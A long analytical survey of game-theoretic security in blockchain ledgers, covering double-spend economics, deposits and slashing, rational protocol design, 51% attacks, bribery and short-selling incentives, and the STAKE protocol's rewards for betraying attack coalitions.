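The market's reaction was far too weak to deter these attacks. In May 2018, attackers double-spent about $17.5 million of Bitcoin Gold. Their block rewards were worth about $11,400, and the fall in price reduced that by an estimated $1,400. After another attack on the currency in 2020, the estimated effect on the price was slightly positive. In all eight cases the outside gain was at least 16 times the block rewards, so the attack would have been profitable even if the coin had become worthless.

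These figures may exaggerate the problem for proof of stake, because the calculation counts only the attacker's rewards and not the coins it already owns. A 12% fall in the coin's price, roughly what the Bitcoin Gold figures imply, would cost someone with $100 million in stake about $12 million. That loss would exceed the gain from seven of the eight attacks, but not from the eighth, which gained $17.5 million.

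### How large a penalty has to be

Many proof-of-stake ledgers therefore require a deposit, which a party forfeits if it signs conflicting blocks. In the model of Karakostas and colleagues, the party also forfeits its rewards and keeps only b. For the infraction to gain it no more than ε, its deposit must be worth at least

b − ε − ρx.

If ε is small, an outside gain of $17.5 million and rewards of $11,400 require a deposit of almost $17.5 million. Ethereum's deposit of 32 ether was worth about $75,000 in April 2021, so the attacker would have to lose about 233 of them. The designer can't calculate the required deposit from the protocol alone, because b depends on what people buy and sell with the coins.

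Users can limit b themselves by waiting longer before they accept a large payment. The longer they wait, the more blocks an attacker has to replace, and the more conflicting signatures it leaves behind. Suppose a block appears in a fraction x of the slots (x no longer stands for a price), and each conflicting block costs the attacker a deposit D and a reward R. While k blocks appear, k/x slots go by, and k(1 − x)/x of them are empty. The attacker may have led the empty slots and stayed silent, in which case it can fill them now without contradicting any earlier signature. The remaining k(2x − 1)/x blocks of its branch are proof of an infraction. For a payment of value v, the recipient should therefore wait for more than

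k = v / [(D + R)(2x − 1)/x]

blocks. If D + R is 100 coins and 80% of the slots have blocks, a payment of 15,000 coins requires more than 200. If abstention reduces the proportion to 60%, the same payment requires more than 450. At 50% the formula gives no finite answer. Parties that switch off to save a little money thus also weaken the penalty for double signing.

The formula accounts for only one payment at a time, which is a serious limitation. An attacker could send 15,000 coins to each of ten sellers at about the same time and reverse all ten payments with one branch. If each seller waited for 201 blocks, the attacker would forfeit about 15,000 coins but gain 150,000. To be safe, a seller would have to know how much the attacker was spending elsewhere.

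### Fixed losses and honest mistakes

A deposit can both cancel the gain from cheating and provide the fixed loss δ that Schwartzbach requires. This is easy to arrange if payments can depend on everything the parties do, but usually they can depend only on partial evidence of it. Schwartzbach proved that payments can turn a game's utilities into any others the designer might want only if the evidence reveals essentially everything that happened.

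When evidence of cheating is poor, penalties must be larger. Suppose a validator gains 10 coins by cheating, and the designer wants cheating to lose 10 coins on average. If the scheme catches every case, a fine of 20 is enough. If it catches one in five, the fine must be 100. In general, a fine F that a cheating validator pays with probability p must satisfy pF ≥ g + δ, where g is the gain from cheating and δ is the average net loss the designer wants.

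Conflicting blocks are good evidence of a deviation because anybody can check the two signatures, but withholding is hard to prove because a withheld block looks the same as one the network delayed. On proof-of-work ledgers, the producer of a block may be unknown, and miners don't have to post a deposit that the protocol could take.

Penalties can also fall on parties that did nothing wrong. The party in the earlier example is due 10 coins and pays 1 to run its node. Suppose it is also fined 4 for being offline. If faults take an honest node offline in 5% of periods, its owner makes 8.8 on average, while one who deliberately stays offline makes 6, so complying is now clearly better. An honest owner whose connection fails half the time makes 7. If the designer raises the fine to 20 for a wider margin, the reliable owner still makes 8 on average, but the owner with the poor connection loses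 1 and does better not to join.

Karakostas and colleagues raise a similar objection to penalties for conflicting blocks. Careful operators keep a backup machine that takes over if the main one fails. If a configuration error makes both run at once, they may sign different blocks and forfeit the deposit. Suppose a backup prevents outages that would cost $50 a year, but creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing a $75,000 deposit. The expected loss is $75 a year, so the operator is better off without the backup, but the ledger then has a less reliable node. Other people may decide not to take part because they fear losing the deposit or don't have $75,000 to lock up.

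## Attacks on ledgers with payoffs from outside the protocol

A double-spender makes its profit outside the ledger. *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks* (Badertscher, Lu and Zikas, 2021) gives the example of a customer who sells 100 coins to an exchange for $5,000. If the customer controls most of the mining power, it can privately build a longer branch that omits the coin transfer, then publish it once the exchange regards the transfer as final. Everybody switches to the longer branch, and the customer has both the $5,000 and the 100 coins. People call this a 51% attack, although any majority of the mining power is enough.

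A utility function that counts only block rewards and costs leaves out this profit. The attacker earns rewards for the blocks on its branch, but it would have earned much the same by mining honestly. An epsilon derived from such a function could therefore be zero for a party that stands to gain $5,000.

### A game between a designer and an attacker

*Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) replaced the game among the parties with a game between a designer and an attacker. The designer publishes a protocol. The attacker reads it and writes an efficient program that takes over some of the parties and makes them deviate. The remaining parties follow the protocol, whatever their interests. Since one attacker controls all the deviating parties, the game covers coalitions, and it also covers outsiders who break into other people's machines.

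The attacker's utility depends on the breaches it causes in an ideal service, the imaginary trusted party that cryptographers use to define security:

1. The analyst weakens the ideal service by adding a command for each breach of interest. For a ledger, one such command splits the agreed history into two branches.
2. The analyst assigns a value to each breach, and a price to anything the attacker has to pay for, such as taking over a party.
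3. The analyst considers all the programs that could use the weakened service to reproduce the effects of the attack on the real protocol. The attacker's utility is the lowest score among these programs, in the circumstances that suit the attacker best.

The definition uses the lowest score because a program could trigger breaches needlessly, and the attacker should get credit only for breaches that its attack makes unavoidable. If no program can reproduce the attack, the attacker's utility is infinite.

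A protocol is attack-payoff secure if the best attack on it earns at most negligibly more than the best attack on the original service, which has no breach commands. Suppose ten parties compute a function of their private inputs. Taking over a party costs the attacker 3, and learning the other inputs is worth 12. The protocol always gives correct results, and it keeps the inputs private unless the attacker controls at least half of the parties. A successful attack therefore requires taking over five parties at a cost of 15, which leaves the attacker with a loss of 3, so the attacker does better not to attack. If the inputs were worth 20, the attacker would gain 5 and the protocol would not be attack-payoff secure.

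When no protocol can pass, the designer can still look for one that minimizes the attacker's profit. Suppose that two parties compute a function, that taking over one of them costs 2, and that breaking either privacy or correctness is worth 10. Whoever learns the result first can stop before the other learns it, as in secret sharing. Garay and colleagues describe a protocol that chooses the first recipient at random. An attacker that must choose its victim in advance then succeeds only half the time and earns at most 10/2 − 2 = 3 on average. For some functions, no protocol can reduce this average profit further.

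### Between an equilibrium and full security

Attack-payoff security compares an attacker's payoff in the real protocol with its payoff under an ideal service, whereas an epsilon-Nash bound compares the payoffs from deviating and complying. The attacker may control any number of parties and may deviate from the protocol, as long as it gains nothing from a breach.

Attack-payoff security is also weaker than security against malicious parties. In one version of the earlier ten-party example, a deviator could destroy 900 belonging to the others and end up with 99.5 instead of 100. If the attacker cares only about its own earnings, that protocol can be attack-payoff secure, even though a malicious party could destroy everyone else's holdings. If somebody pays the attacker 10 for the damage, the protocol fails both tests. Badertscher, Garay and colleagues (2018), in *But Why Does It Work?*, note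 that requiring attack-payoff security for every possible utility function makes it equivalent to security against malicious parties.

*SoK* objects that the framework leaves out irrational attackers, and that an analyst's list of breaches may not cover every attack. The framework partly protects against an incomplete list by assigning infinite utility to attacks that the weakened service cannot reproduce, because such an attack would block the proof. But this does not help when the analyst lists a breach but undervalues it.

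### Bitcoin without an honest majority

The 2018 paper asked why large mining pools had not colluded to break Bitcoin. It gave the attacker the utility

R · x · E(B) − c · E(Q),

where R is the reward for a block in coins, x is the price of a coin, B is the number of the attacker's blocks that enter the ledger for good, c is the cost of computing one hash, and Q is the number of hashes the attacker computes. E stands for the average over the random choices.

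Badertscher and colleagues first assumed that every block earns the same reward. They proved that no coalition of miners, whatever its size, then gains by deviating at any coin price. Its best strategy is to mine as the protocol prescribes while making sure that its own blocks reach the other miners first. They call this property strong attack-payoff security. This result agrees with the earlier ones for absolute rewards at a fixed difficulty.

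This result alone does not explain why the other miners keep working, because the game assumes that they follow the protocol. The paper therefore gives the designer a utility too, equal to the honest miners' earnings minus a very large penalty if the ledger forks. Following Bitcoin's rules is then the best response on both sides if mining is profitable on average, but not if the price falls so far that mining loses money.

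With transaction fees, the results still hold if there are always enough payments with the maximum fee to fill every block up to the highest possible reward, but they fail for some other distributions of fees. Suppose a few payments offer 50 coins in fees and the rest offer almost nothing. An attacker with, say, two thirds of the mining power might put the valuable payments on two competing branches and keep both alive until it has collected the fees on each. If honest miners hold most of the power, this attack is not feasible, and the only remaining temptation is to hide valuable payments from other miners in order to collect the fees. Badertscher and colleagues suggest fixing the total reward per block, which would remove the differences that lead miners to compete for particular blocks.

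These theorems assume that miners and users are different people, so a miner cares about the payments in a block only for their fees. A double-spender is both a miner and a user. The analysis therefore leaves out double-spending, the most obvious use for a majority of the mining power, and cannot explain why nobody has used a majority to double-spend on Bitcoin.

### Adding the profit from double spending

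The 2021 paper first made the obvious correction of adding a payoff F for a successful fork to the attacker's utility. To the authors' surprise, Bitcoin still passed the test for every F that grows no faster than a polynomial in the security parameter, if mining is profitable on average.

The definition of strong attack-payoff security places no fixed limit on how long the attacker can mine. Suppose honest mining brings a profit of $1,000 a day and a fork would bring $10 million. An honest miner makes $10 million in 10,000 days, or about 27 years, so a patient enough miner has no need to attack. Including the cost of buying machines does not change this, because a miner can recover that cost by mining longer. Badertscher and colleagues proved that if honest mining can earn unlimited amounts, every protocol is strongly attack-payoff secure. Meeting the definition is therefore no evidence that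 Bitcoin is secure. The long-run averages in the analysis of inertial mining had a similar defect.

Making F larger than every polynomial would cause the opposite problem, because attacking would then always pay. In the paper's model, the value of a block reward instead declines over time, until an hour of mining costs more than it earns. This condition, called "limited horizons", can represent inflation, uncertainty about the future or a miner's plan to leave.

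Suppose a day of mining costs $900, and the rewards are worth $1,000 on the first day and $10 less on each day after that. The profit is $100 on the first day, $90 on the second and zero on the eleventh, so the total profit from honest mining is at most $550. A $5,000 double-spend is worth more than that, so it can now affect whether a miner stays honest.

In general, the attack is better than honest mining if

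F > H − G + C,

where H is the most that honest mining could earn, G is the profit from mining during the attack (negative if mining loses money), and C is the cost of acquiring the machines. (The printed theorem subtracts C. This must be a slip, because it would make attacks more attractive as machines became more expensive.) If honest mining could earn $50,000, and an attacker would have to rent $400,000 worth of computing power to produce blocks worth $300,000, the attack pays once the double-spend exceeds $150,000.

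Badertscher and colleagues applied the model to Ethereum Classic, a proof-of-work currency that had suffered three such attacks in August 2020. Using figures from February 2021, they found that an attacker who planned to stay for only a week should rent machines, because buying them at $3,000 each would have cost more than the double-spend brought in. Over 40 weeks, buying was far better, because honest mining helped pay for the machines. When rental prices were high, renting machines to mine honestly lost money, but renting them to attack could still be profitable.

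This agreement with events is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the new utility function was chosen after the old one was known to have failed. A stronger test would be to predict which currencies attackers will leave alone. Rental prices probably explain part of the difference. The 2021 paper cites an estimate that a majority of Bitcoin Gold's mining power cost a few hundred dollars an hour, whereas *SoK* estimates that half of Bitcoin's mining power cost about $670,000 an hour in May 2019.

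### Waiting until an attack no longer pays

An exchange can protect itself by waiting for more blocks before it treats a payment as final. If most miners are honest, the wait only has to be long enough to make accidental or lucky forks extremely unlikely. Badertscher and colleagues proved that a longer wait can also deter a majority attacker whose utility has a limited horizon.

An attack is measured by its budget, the number of hashes the attacker computes beyond the limit within which Bitcoin is secure, and by the number of rounds over which the attacker computes them. A large budget can put many recent blocks at risk of reversal. But after a certain time, each further round of mining loses money, and eventually these losses exceed F plus any profit the attacker made earlier. This limits the size of the attacks that a rational party would consider. If the exchange waits for more blocks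 than the largest of these attacks could reverse, forking the ledger is no longer profitable.

The required wait is sensitive to rental prices. The paper's figures for Ethereum Classic assume that honest mining is profitable for three days. At the lowest rental price considered, an attack could remain worthwhile for up to 24 days. The limit fell to 10.5 days at twice that price and to about two days at six times that price. A wait of more than three weeks would make the currency useless for most payments.

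The designer also needs an upper limit on F. As with deposits, one branch can reverse payments to many recipients, so an exchange can't calculate a safe wait from the size of its own payment alone. The theorem also leaves some constants in the formula unspecified, so it shows that a safe wait exists but not how many hours it lasts.

### Bribes and bets against the currency

*SoK* credits Joseph Bonneau with the observation, published in 2016, that an attacker could rent hardware for the length of an attack, which is much cheaper than buying it, or could do without hardware and pay existing miners to mine in a certain way. Later researchers showed that programs running on a ledger can make these payments automatically, so the attacker and the miners don't have to trust each other.

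A bribe can be far smaller than the damage it causes. Suppose 100 equal miners each own machines worth $10,000, which would lose half their value after a successful attack. A briber needs 51 miners to join and promises to make up for any block rewards they lose. If each miner thinks there is a 0.1% chance that its own decision will determine whether the attack succeeds, its expected loss from joining is $5, so an extra $6 is enough to persuade it. The briber can therefore destroy $500,000 of equipment value by paying $306 on top of the lost rewards.

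If the honest profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium for the rewards inside the protocol, and no party can gain more than b from bribes or other outside payoffs by deviating, then the profile is an (ε + b)-Nash equilibrium for the total payoff. The cryptography that makes ε small does not affect b, so a bribe of 1,000 coins raises Ouroboros' bound in the earlier example from 0.0009 coins to 1,000.0009.

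A party can also create an outside payoff for itself by short selling. It borrows coins, sells them and later buys the same number back to return to the lender, which is profitable if the price has fallen. If the earlier holder, whose $100 million stake loses $12 million in an attack, has also sold $150 million worth of coins short, it gains $18 million from the same 12% fall in price. It comes out $6 million ahead before fees, so its stake no longer gives it a reason to protect the ledger.

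Ford and Böhme (2019) drew a general conclusion from this in *Rationality is self-defeating in permissionless systems*. According to the summary in *Rational Censorship Attack* (Yeo and Zhang, 2025), anyone who assumes that participants are rational must also allow that they can profit in the wider economy. If the ledger is only a small part of that economy, outside gains from attacking it can exceed anything the protocol pays for compliance. Rationality then can't guarantee good behaviour, because rational participants have a reason to attack.

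Yeo and Zhang reply that outside interests can deter attacks as well as encourage them. An exchange that depends on trading fees, for example, may lose far more from an attack than it could earn by joining one. Short sellers also have to find lenders and buyers for the coins, and a very large bet just before an attack may move the price or reveal who was behind it. Ford and Böhme's argument therefore doesn't establish that attacking is always profitable, but it does show that a designer can't find an upper limit on b by studying the protocol, because b depends on markets that may not exist when the designer writes the code.

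### The running cost of deterrence

Even if the designer knew the largest possible prize, deterring an attack could be very expensive. In *Trust at Scale*, Budish (2025) reasons that miners keep joining until the cost of their work equals what the ledger pays them, and that the ledger is secure only if a majority attack costs more than it brings in. Budish concludes that the recurring payments to miners must be large compared with the one-off gain from an attack.

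In its simplest form, suppose miners receive P dollars an hour in total, and therefore also spend P an hour. An attacker who has to match them for T hours spends about P · T. To deter an attack worth V, the ledger must pay

P > V/T.

At the 2019 Bitcoin figure of $670,000 an hour, a six-hour attack costs about $4 million. Miners spending at that rate spend $5.9 billion a year, but this deters only attacks worth less than $4 million. The required payment rises in proportion to the value of the attack, so to deter one worth $100 million, the ledger would have to pay $16.7 million an hour, or about $146 billion a year.

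This calculation overstates the ledger's security, because a successful attacker also collects the rewards for the blocks on its own branch. If rented machines cost exactly what mining earns, those rewards pay for the attack whether it lasts six hours or 60, so waiting longer wouldn't help. The 2021 theorem on longer waits avoids this difficulty by assuming that mining eventually loses money.

In slides from 2019, Budish said that specialised mining machines partly explained why nobody had attacked Bitcoin. Suppose these machines are worth $5 billion in total and have no other use. An attacker who owns half of them would lose $2.5 billion if the attack made the currency worthless, so it would not attack for a gain of $100 million. But this protection depends on a collapse in the price. The attacks on Bitcoin Gold were not followed by a collapse, and an attacker who had sold the currency short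 would profit from one.

Another answer is to change the protocol so that attackers lose something they own, as deposits in proof-of-stake ledgers are meant to ensure. If an attacker needs half of all deposits and would forfeit that half, total deposits of $200 million put $100 million at risk. At a return of 5% a year, holders would want $10 million for locking up the $200 million, rather than $146 billion. The penalty is hard to enforce because a majority that controls the ledger can refuse to record it. Mueller-Frank and colleagues mention a 2024 design by Leshno, Shi and Pass that gives stronger economic guarantees while keeping participation open to everyone. Budish also limits the argument to ledgers that have no implicit support from the law. A thief who has to sell stolen coins through an exchange that verifies its customers' identities may face prosecution as well as the cost of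 mining.

### When everyone expects the others to attack

Attackers may profit without bribes or bets if they can share the ledger's own rewards among fewer people. In Yeo and Zhang's model, one participant publicly invites the others to form a group with enough power to run the ledger alone. Those who want to join declare their power and are admitted in random order until the group has enough. Its members then ignore messages from everybody else and divide all the rewards in proportion to their power.

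Suppose ten participants each have 10% of the power, and the ledger works as long as participants with more than 55% take part. A group that excludes the others then needs six members. Each member's share of the rewards rises from 10% to 16.7%, while the four excluded participants get nothing.

If everyone else accepts the invitation, the attack will succeed whatever the remaining participant does. That participant will get nothing if it refuses but may get one of the places if it accepts, so accepting is its best response. The participant who issues the invitation gains by doing so because it is sure of a place. Yeo and Zhang prove that issuing the invitation, accepting it and declaring one's true power form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the equilibrium still holds after the invitation has gone out.

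Most participants are worse off in this equilibrium than if nobody had attacked. Nine people compete for the five remaining places, so each has a 5/9 chance of receiving 16.7%, or 9.3% on average. Without the attack, each would have received 10%, but they accept because they fear being excluded.

The model assumes that nobody has enough power to veto the group, that excluding only a few participants goes unnoticed, and that excluding more would cause a ruinous fall in the coin's price. Excluding four participants out of ten would almost certainly be noticed. With 100 equal participants, excluding four would be easier to pass off as network trouble, but each member's income would rise by only 4.2%. Yeo and Zhang acknowledge that nobody has observed such attacks. They suggest that small ones may have escaped detection, that real participants are not fully rational, and that a public invitation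 leaves evidence against whoever posted it.

They consider two defences. The first is to pay out less when fewer participants take part. The payout has to fall by a larger proportion than participation does, because in the ten-person example, six participants sharing 60% of the original payout would each earn as much as before. But once the group controls the ledger, it can change the payment rule. The second defence is for several people to issue rival invitations at the same moment, which may divide the volunteers so that no group becomes large enough. This fails if everybody expects the others to accept whichever invitation appears first.

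The honest profile in the ten-person example is also an equilibrium. If the other participants ignore invitations, one volunteer cannot make the group large enough, so it earns 10% whether it accepts or not. No one can gain by deviating alone, so ε is zero. It is also zero when everyone accepts. The bounds for coalitions with less than half of the power do not exclude this outcome, because the group has a majority.

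There are alternatives to honest play besides the attack. *SoK* cites work by Kroll and colleagues, who found an equilibrium in which all miners follow Bitcoin's standard software, and infinitely many others in which they do something else, such as agreeing to change a rule. A party cannot infer from an epsilon bound on the honest profile that the others will choose that equilibrium.

In the ten-person example, honest play is also the more fragile of the two equilibria, because accepting an invitation is never worse than ignoring it and is better if enough others accept. Silence has a similar advantage over honest play in secret sharing.

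Honest play is more stable if accepting lowers a participant's payoff, for example because it risks being identified. Suppose an honest participant earns 100, a member of the group earns 167, and accepting reduces a participant's payoff by c whether or not the attack goes ahead. A participant believes that all the others will accept with probability q, and that otherwise none will. Before subtracting c, accepting gains it an average of 92.6 in the first case and nothing in the second, so it accepts if 92.6q is greater than c. If c is 1, a 1.1% chance that the others will accept is enough for it to join. If c is 50, because participants are known by name and could be expelled, it joins only if it thinks the attack is more likely than not.

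## STAKE and its forerunners: rational coalitions together with malicious parties

An epsilon-Nash bound limits what one party can gain by deviating while everyone else complies. On a real network, some machine owners may collude while other machines are broken or hostile, and the colluders may profit from the damage those machines cause. Naderi and Gramoli designed STAKE, their 2026 proof-of-stake ledger, for this combination. They argue that it prevents double-spending even if just over a third of the parties are honest.

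### Resilience, immunity and robustness

STAKE's definitions go back to Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*. The honest profile is k-resilient if, for every coalition C of at most k parties and every deviation they might agree on,

Uᵢ(all comply) ≥ Uᵢ(C deviates, the rest comply)  for every member i of C.

Not even one member may gain, so a 1-resilient profile is simply a Nash equilibrium. The profile is t-immune if, for every set T of at most t parties and whatever they do,

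Uⱼ(T deviates, the rest comply) ≥ Uⱼ(all comply)  for every party j outside T.

Resilience limits how much deviators can gain, and immunity limits how much they can harm others. Neither implies the other. In the earlier example with ten parties, a deviator in the modified protocol A loses half a coin by destroying 900, so A is 1-resilient but not 1-immune. In protocol B, a deviator gains 5 and harms nobody, so B is 1-immune but not 1-resilient.

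Immunity matters because some people's utilities will differ from what the designer expects. Abraham and colleagues mention the file-sharing network Gnutella, where almost 70% of users shared nothing, as self-interest would suggest, but the top 1% of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

A (k,t)-robust profile is supposed to combine the two protections. The inequality is

Uᵢ(T deviates, the rest comply) ≥ Uᵢ(T and C deviate, the rest comply)  for every member i of C,

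where T has at most t parties, C has at most k, and the two don't overlap. Rational parties thus have no reason to join in, whatever the malicious ones do. In the approximate version, members of C may gain up to ε.

Abraham and colleagues asked when parties can replace a trusted mediator with messages among themselves and keep the robustness they had with the mediator. The answer depends on the tools available to the designer. One is a punishment, a response that leaves every coalition member worse off than if they had all complied. In secret sharing, silence is such a punishment. The last column gives the largest coalition tolerated when one of 13 parties may be malicious.

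| Available to the designer | Sufficient condition | Largest k |
|---|---|---|
| private channels only | 3(k + t) < n | 3 |
| a punishment and knowledge of the utilities | 2k + 3t < n | 4 |
| cryptography and knowledge of the utilities | 2(k + t) < n | 5 |
| cryptography, a punishment and knowledge of the utilities | k + 2t < n | 10 |

With cryptography, the result is only an ε-equilibrium. All four conditions assume that messages arrive on time. If message delays are unbounded, the first condition becomes 4(k + t) < n, according to *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021), and the coalition in the example shrinks from three to two.

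Abraham and colleagues conjectured that all four conditions are tight, meaning that some games have no solution when the two sides are equal, but in 2006 they had only sketched a proof. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) extended an impossibility result by Yuval Heller to cases with malicious parties.

### The BAR model, and whether resilience is too strict

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) divides parties into three classes. Byzantine parties deviate from the protocol arbitrarily because they are broken, misconfigured or malicious. Altruistic parties always follow it, and rational parties deviate when it benefits them. FlightPath was also designed for this model. According to *BAR Games* (Clement, Napper and colleagues), a protocol for such a mixture must keep its guarantees to every non-Byzantine party,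 and following it must be in rational parties' interest.

Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki (2024) argue in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* that equilibria that resist coalitions rarely exist and do not always predict what people do. A designer who insists on one may have to reject every available protocol, including some that would work well. Their own notion, the BAR Nash equilibrium, considers one rational deviator at a time. Each rational party chooses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff over everything the Byzantine parties might do. Such an equilibrium exists in a large class of games, but it does not protect against collusion among rational parties.

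Other definitions still consider coalitions but impose a weaker condition. A t-strong equilibrium requires only that at least one member of each deviating coalition fails to gain. *Rational Fair Consensus in the GOSSIP Model* (Clementi, Gualà and colleagues, 2018) uses a probabilistic form of it. Suppose that A and B can deviate together so that A gains 30 and B loses 5. This violates resilience but not the weaker condition. Resilience seems the better test here, because A can pay B 6 and leave both better off. If A gained only 3, it could not cover B's loss and still profit, but the protocol would still fail the resilience test.

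Abraham and colleagues defend the strict version because one party may have hijacked the other members' machines, or may be threatening them. That is a good reason on an open network, where one person can run many nodes, but a weaker one where the parties are separate companies. They also mention an older objection from economics, that some deals would fail because the members would then cheat each other. STAKE is designed to make every deal to attack the ledger fail in this way.

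### Why consensus needs more than two thirds

STAKE starts from ordinary consensus, in which a committee votes on each block before adding it to the chain. Suppose a committee has 100 members, up to 33 of whom may be malicious, and its network has no known limit on delays. The committee must be able to add a block with only 67 votes, because the other 33 may never arrive and members can't tell a silent member from a slow one.

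Now suppose there are 34 attackers. They delay messages so that the 66 honest members split into two groups of 33, and they sign both groups' blocks. Each block gets 33 + 34 = 67 votes, so the attackers can spend the same coins on both branches. With 33 attackers this fails, because the smaller honest group has at most 33 members and its block gets at most 66 votes. Consensus therefore requires more than two thirds of the members to be honest if all the others may be malicious.

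Larger coalitions can create more branches. Three branches take more than half of the committee, and four take more than five ninths.

Naderi and Gramoli keep the limit of 33 malicious members but allow up to 66 attackers in total, provided the other attackers are rational. That leaves 34 honest members, or one third plus one.

### How STAKE pays for betrayal

Every committee member locks up a stake. The rest of its coins are liquid, which means that it can spend them, and potentially double-spend them. When malicious members plan an attack, they invite the rational ones to join. STAKE tries to make it more profitable to accept the invitation and then inform on the others:

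1. The committee votes on a block. Members sign every message, so anyone who votes for two conflicting blocks leaves proof of fraud.
2. A betrayer pretends to join the attack and collects contradictory signatures from at least 34 attackers, including its own.
3. Each member sends out an encrypted message with either the block it accepted or its proof of fraud. Members exchange lists of the messages they have received, and only then release their keys. This is the commit-reveal phase.
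4. Honest members countersign any proof that arrived before the keys came out. A betrayer needs 34 countersignatures from members whom its proof does not accuse.
5. The protocol takes the stakes of all the attackers and divides them equally among the recognised betrayers. Each betrayer also gets its own stake back as liquid coins, and sits out the voting for a fixed number of rounds.

The encryption keeps the attackers from learning that somebody has betrayed them until it is too late to pose as betrayers themselves. The equal division removes the need to decide who reported first, which members could not agree on when messages arrive in different orders.

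One betrayer may not be enough to warn both groups of honest members in time. The warning is certain to reach both in time only if more than (k + t)/2 − n/6 members betray. With k = 33 rational and t = 33 malicious attackers in a committee of n = 100, at least 17 must betray, which is just over half of the rational members.

### Choosing the stake

The stake s must be large enough relative to a member's liquid funds ℓ. Suppose the protocol catches f malicious attackers. If all k rational members betray, they share f stakes, so each gains fs/k. If they all attack instead, each loses its stake but may spend ℓ twice.

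Naderi and Gramoli picture the network as a disk with honest members spread evenly over it. To split it in two, the attackers must block all messages across two radii. If each of these isolation attacks succeeds with probability p, independently of the other, the double-spend succeeds with probability p². Betrayal is therefore better if

fs/k > p²ℓ − s, or equivalently s/ℓ > p² · k/(f + k).

If the malicious members also bribe the rational ones with their stolen money, the gain from attacking rises by a factor of 1 + f/k, and the condition becomes s/ℓ > p².

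With equal numbers of rational and malicious attackers, the first condition is s/ℓ > p²/2. In the paper's main example, p = 0.001 and liquid funds are $1 billion, so a stake of $500 is enough without bribery and $1,000 with it. For p = 0.1 and liquid funds of $1,000, the stake must be $5 without bribery and $10 with it.

These sums are small because p is assumed to be small. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the $500 to $50,000. Naderi and Gramoli point out that successful double-spends are rare and that splitting a modern network is difficult. But their security model lets the adversary control all message delays for an unknown period. Such an adversary could split the network at will, so p would be 1, and the stake would have to exceed half of the liquid funds, or all of them if bribery is possible.

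The calculation also undercounts repeated attempts. It assumes at least three isolation attacks when estimating the chance of three or more branches, but only two when estimating the chance of a double-spend. With three attempts at p = 0.1, exactly two succeed with probability 2.7%, compared with 1% for two successes in two attempts, and all three succeed with probability 0.1%. An attacker gains ℓ in the first case and 2ℓ in the second, or 0.029ℓ on average. With bribery, the stake for $1,000 should then be more than $29 instead of $10.

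The proof includes the profit from three or more branches in ε and requires s/ℓ to be much larger than ε. For p = 0.1 and three attempts, its bound on the probability of three branches is 2%, twice the proposed stake ratio of 1%. The true probability is much lower, so the problem is mostly that the bound is loose, but the theorem as stated does not support the $10 figure. At p = 0.001, the same bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, well below the required ratio.

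Two further assumptions concern money. The first is that everyone has the same ratio of stake to liquid funds, but a person could keep most of their coins in a second account with no stake, and members cannot tell that one person owns both. The second is that bribes are funded only by the double-spend, but a briber with outside money, such as a short seller, could offer more.

### Does the inequality protect honest parties?

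STAKE's definition of an ε-(k,t)-robust equilibrium compares two situations, both with an attack under way:

Uᵢ(T attacks, K betrays) ≥ Uᵢ(T and K attack) − ε.

K is the set of rational members, T is the set of malicious ones, and everyone else complies. This definition does not provide t-immunity, although Naderi and Gramoli write that it provides both k-resilience and t-immunity. Testing for immunity requires comparing an attack with no attack, but the malicious members attack in both cases that the definition compares.

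Suppose a rational member would get 100 by betraying and 90 by attacking, and the malicious members take 50 from every other member, whatever those members do. The payoffs fall to 50 and 40. The inequality still holds with ε = 0, although every honest member has lost 50.

The 2006 definition has a similar gap. Its inequality for (k,t)-robustness covers only members of the coalition C, so it requires nothing when k is zero, even though the text treats that case as immunity. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* closes the gap by making t-immunity a separate condition.

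The underlying consensus protocol gives STAKE's honest members some protection. A coalition of fewer than a third of the members cannot create a fork, whatever their motives, which is ordinary security against malicious parties. If rational members join and bring the coalition to a third or more, honest members depend on enough of its members betraying it. If the attack succeeds, everyone eventually settles on one branch by a fixed rule, and a seller who was paid on the other branch may lose the payment.

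The inequality also does not rule out silence by rational members. The proof assumes that they keep sending messages. In the committee of 100, each step of the commit-reveal phase needs 67 messages, and the 34 honest and 33 rational members can together send exactly 67. If the malicious members stay silent, a single rational member can stop the ledger by also staying silent.

*Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* (Srivastava and Gujar, 2024) shows how much depends on this assumption. If rational parties benefit from stopping the ledger, no protocol can be robust when rational and malicious parties together make up between a third and a half of the committee. Nobody can punish them, because they can blame the network for their silence. If they only want to censor certain payments, they can stay silent whenever an honest member proposes a block and leave those payments out of their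 own blocks. The ledger keeps growing, and again there is no proof of wrongdoing.

### From one round to many

The idea of rewarding betrayal comes from *TRAP* (2021), a consensus protocol by Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli. It tolerates k rational and t Byzantine parties if n exceeds both 3k/2 + 3t and 2(k + t), so it needs an honest majority. They proved that, for a single decision, no protocol can tolerate this many without some form of bait.

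Srivastava and Gujar found a second, undesirable equilibrium in protocols of this type. In a committee of 100 with 49 attackers, a fork fails only if at least eight attackers betray the others. A lone betrayer can't stop the fork and gets no reward, while a loyal member shares the profit, so staying loyal is a best response when the others do.

The coalition has another way to keep its members loyal if the interaction is repeated. Suppose each rational member gains 10 per round from collusion and could gain 30 once by betraying the coalition. Betrayal is better in a single round, but over many rounds the members can agree to end all collusion as soon as one of them betrays. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, continued loyalty is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Betrayal is better only if each round counts for less than two thirds as much as the one before.

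The original equilibrium remains. If all rational parties betray in every round regardless of what happened before, none of them can gain by changing strategy alone. But resistance to coalitions may be lost. Reynouard and colleagues explain that a coalition can take revenge on a betrayer by refusing to readmit it, and the betrayer may then lose more than it gained.

Naderi and Gramoli respond by making betrayal more profitable than a successful conspiracy in every round, so that the threat of exclusion does not deter it. With a stake of $10, liquid funds of $1,000, p = 0.1 and no bribery, mutual betrayal earns each rational member $10, while a joint attack earns nothing on average. If the value of p is right, this answers the threat of revenge well.

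Naderi and Gramoli call betrayal a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do, but they calculate the reward on the assumption that enough others betray too. They do not work out the case of a lone betrayer. If the attempt to split the network fails, a lone betrayer may well get its proof through and collect a large reward, which would favour betrayal.

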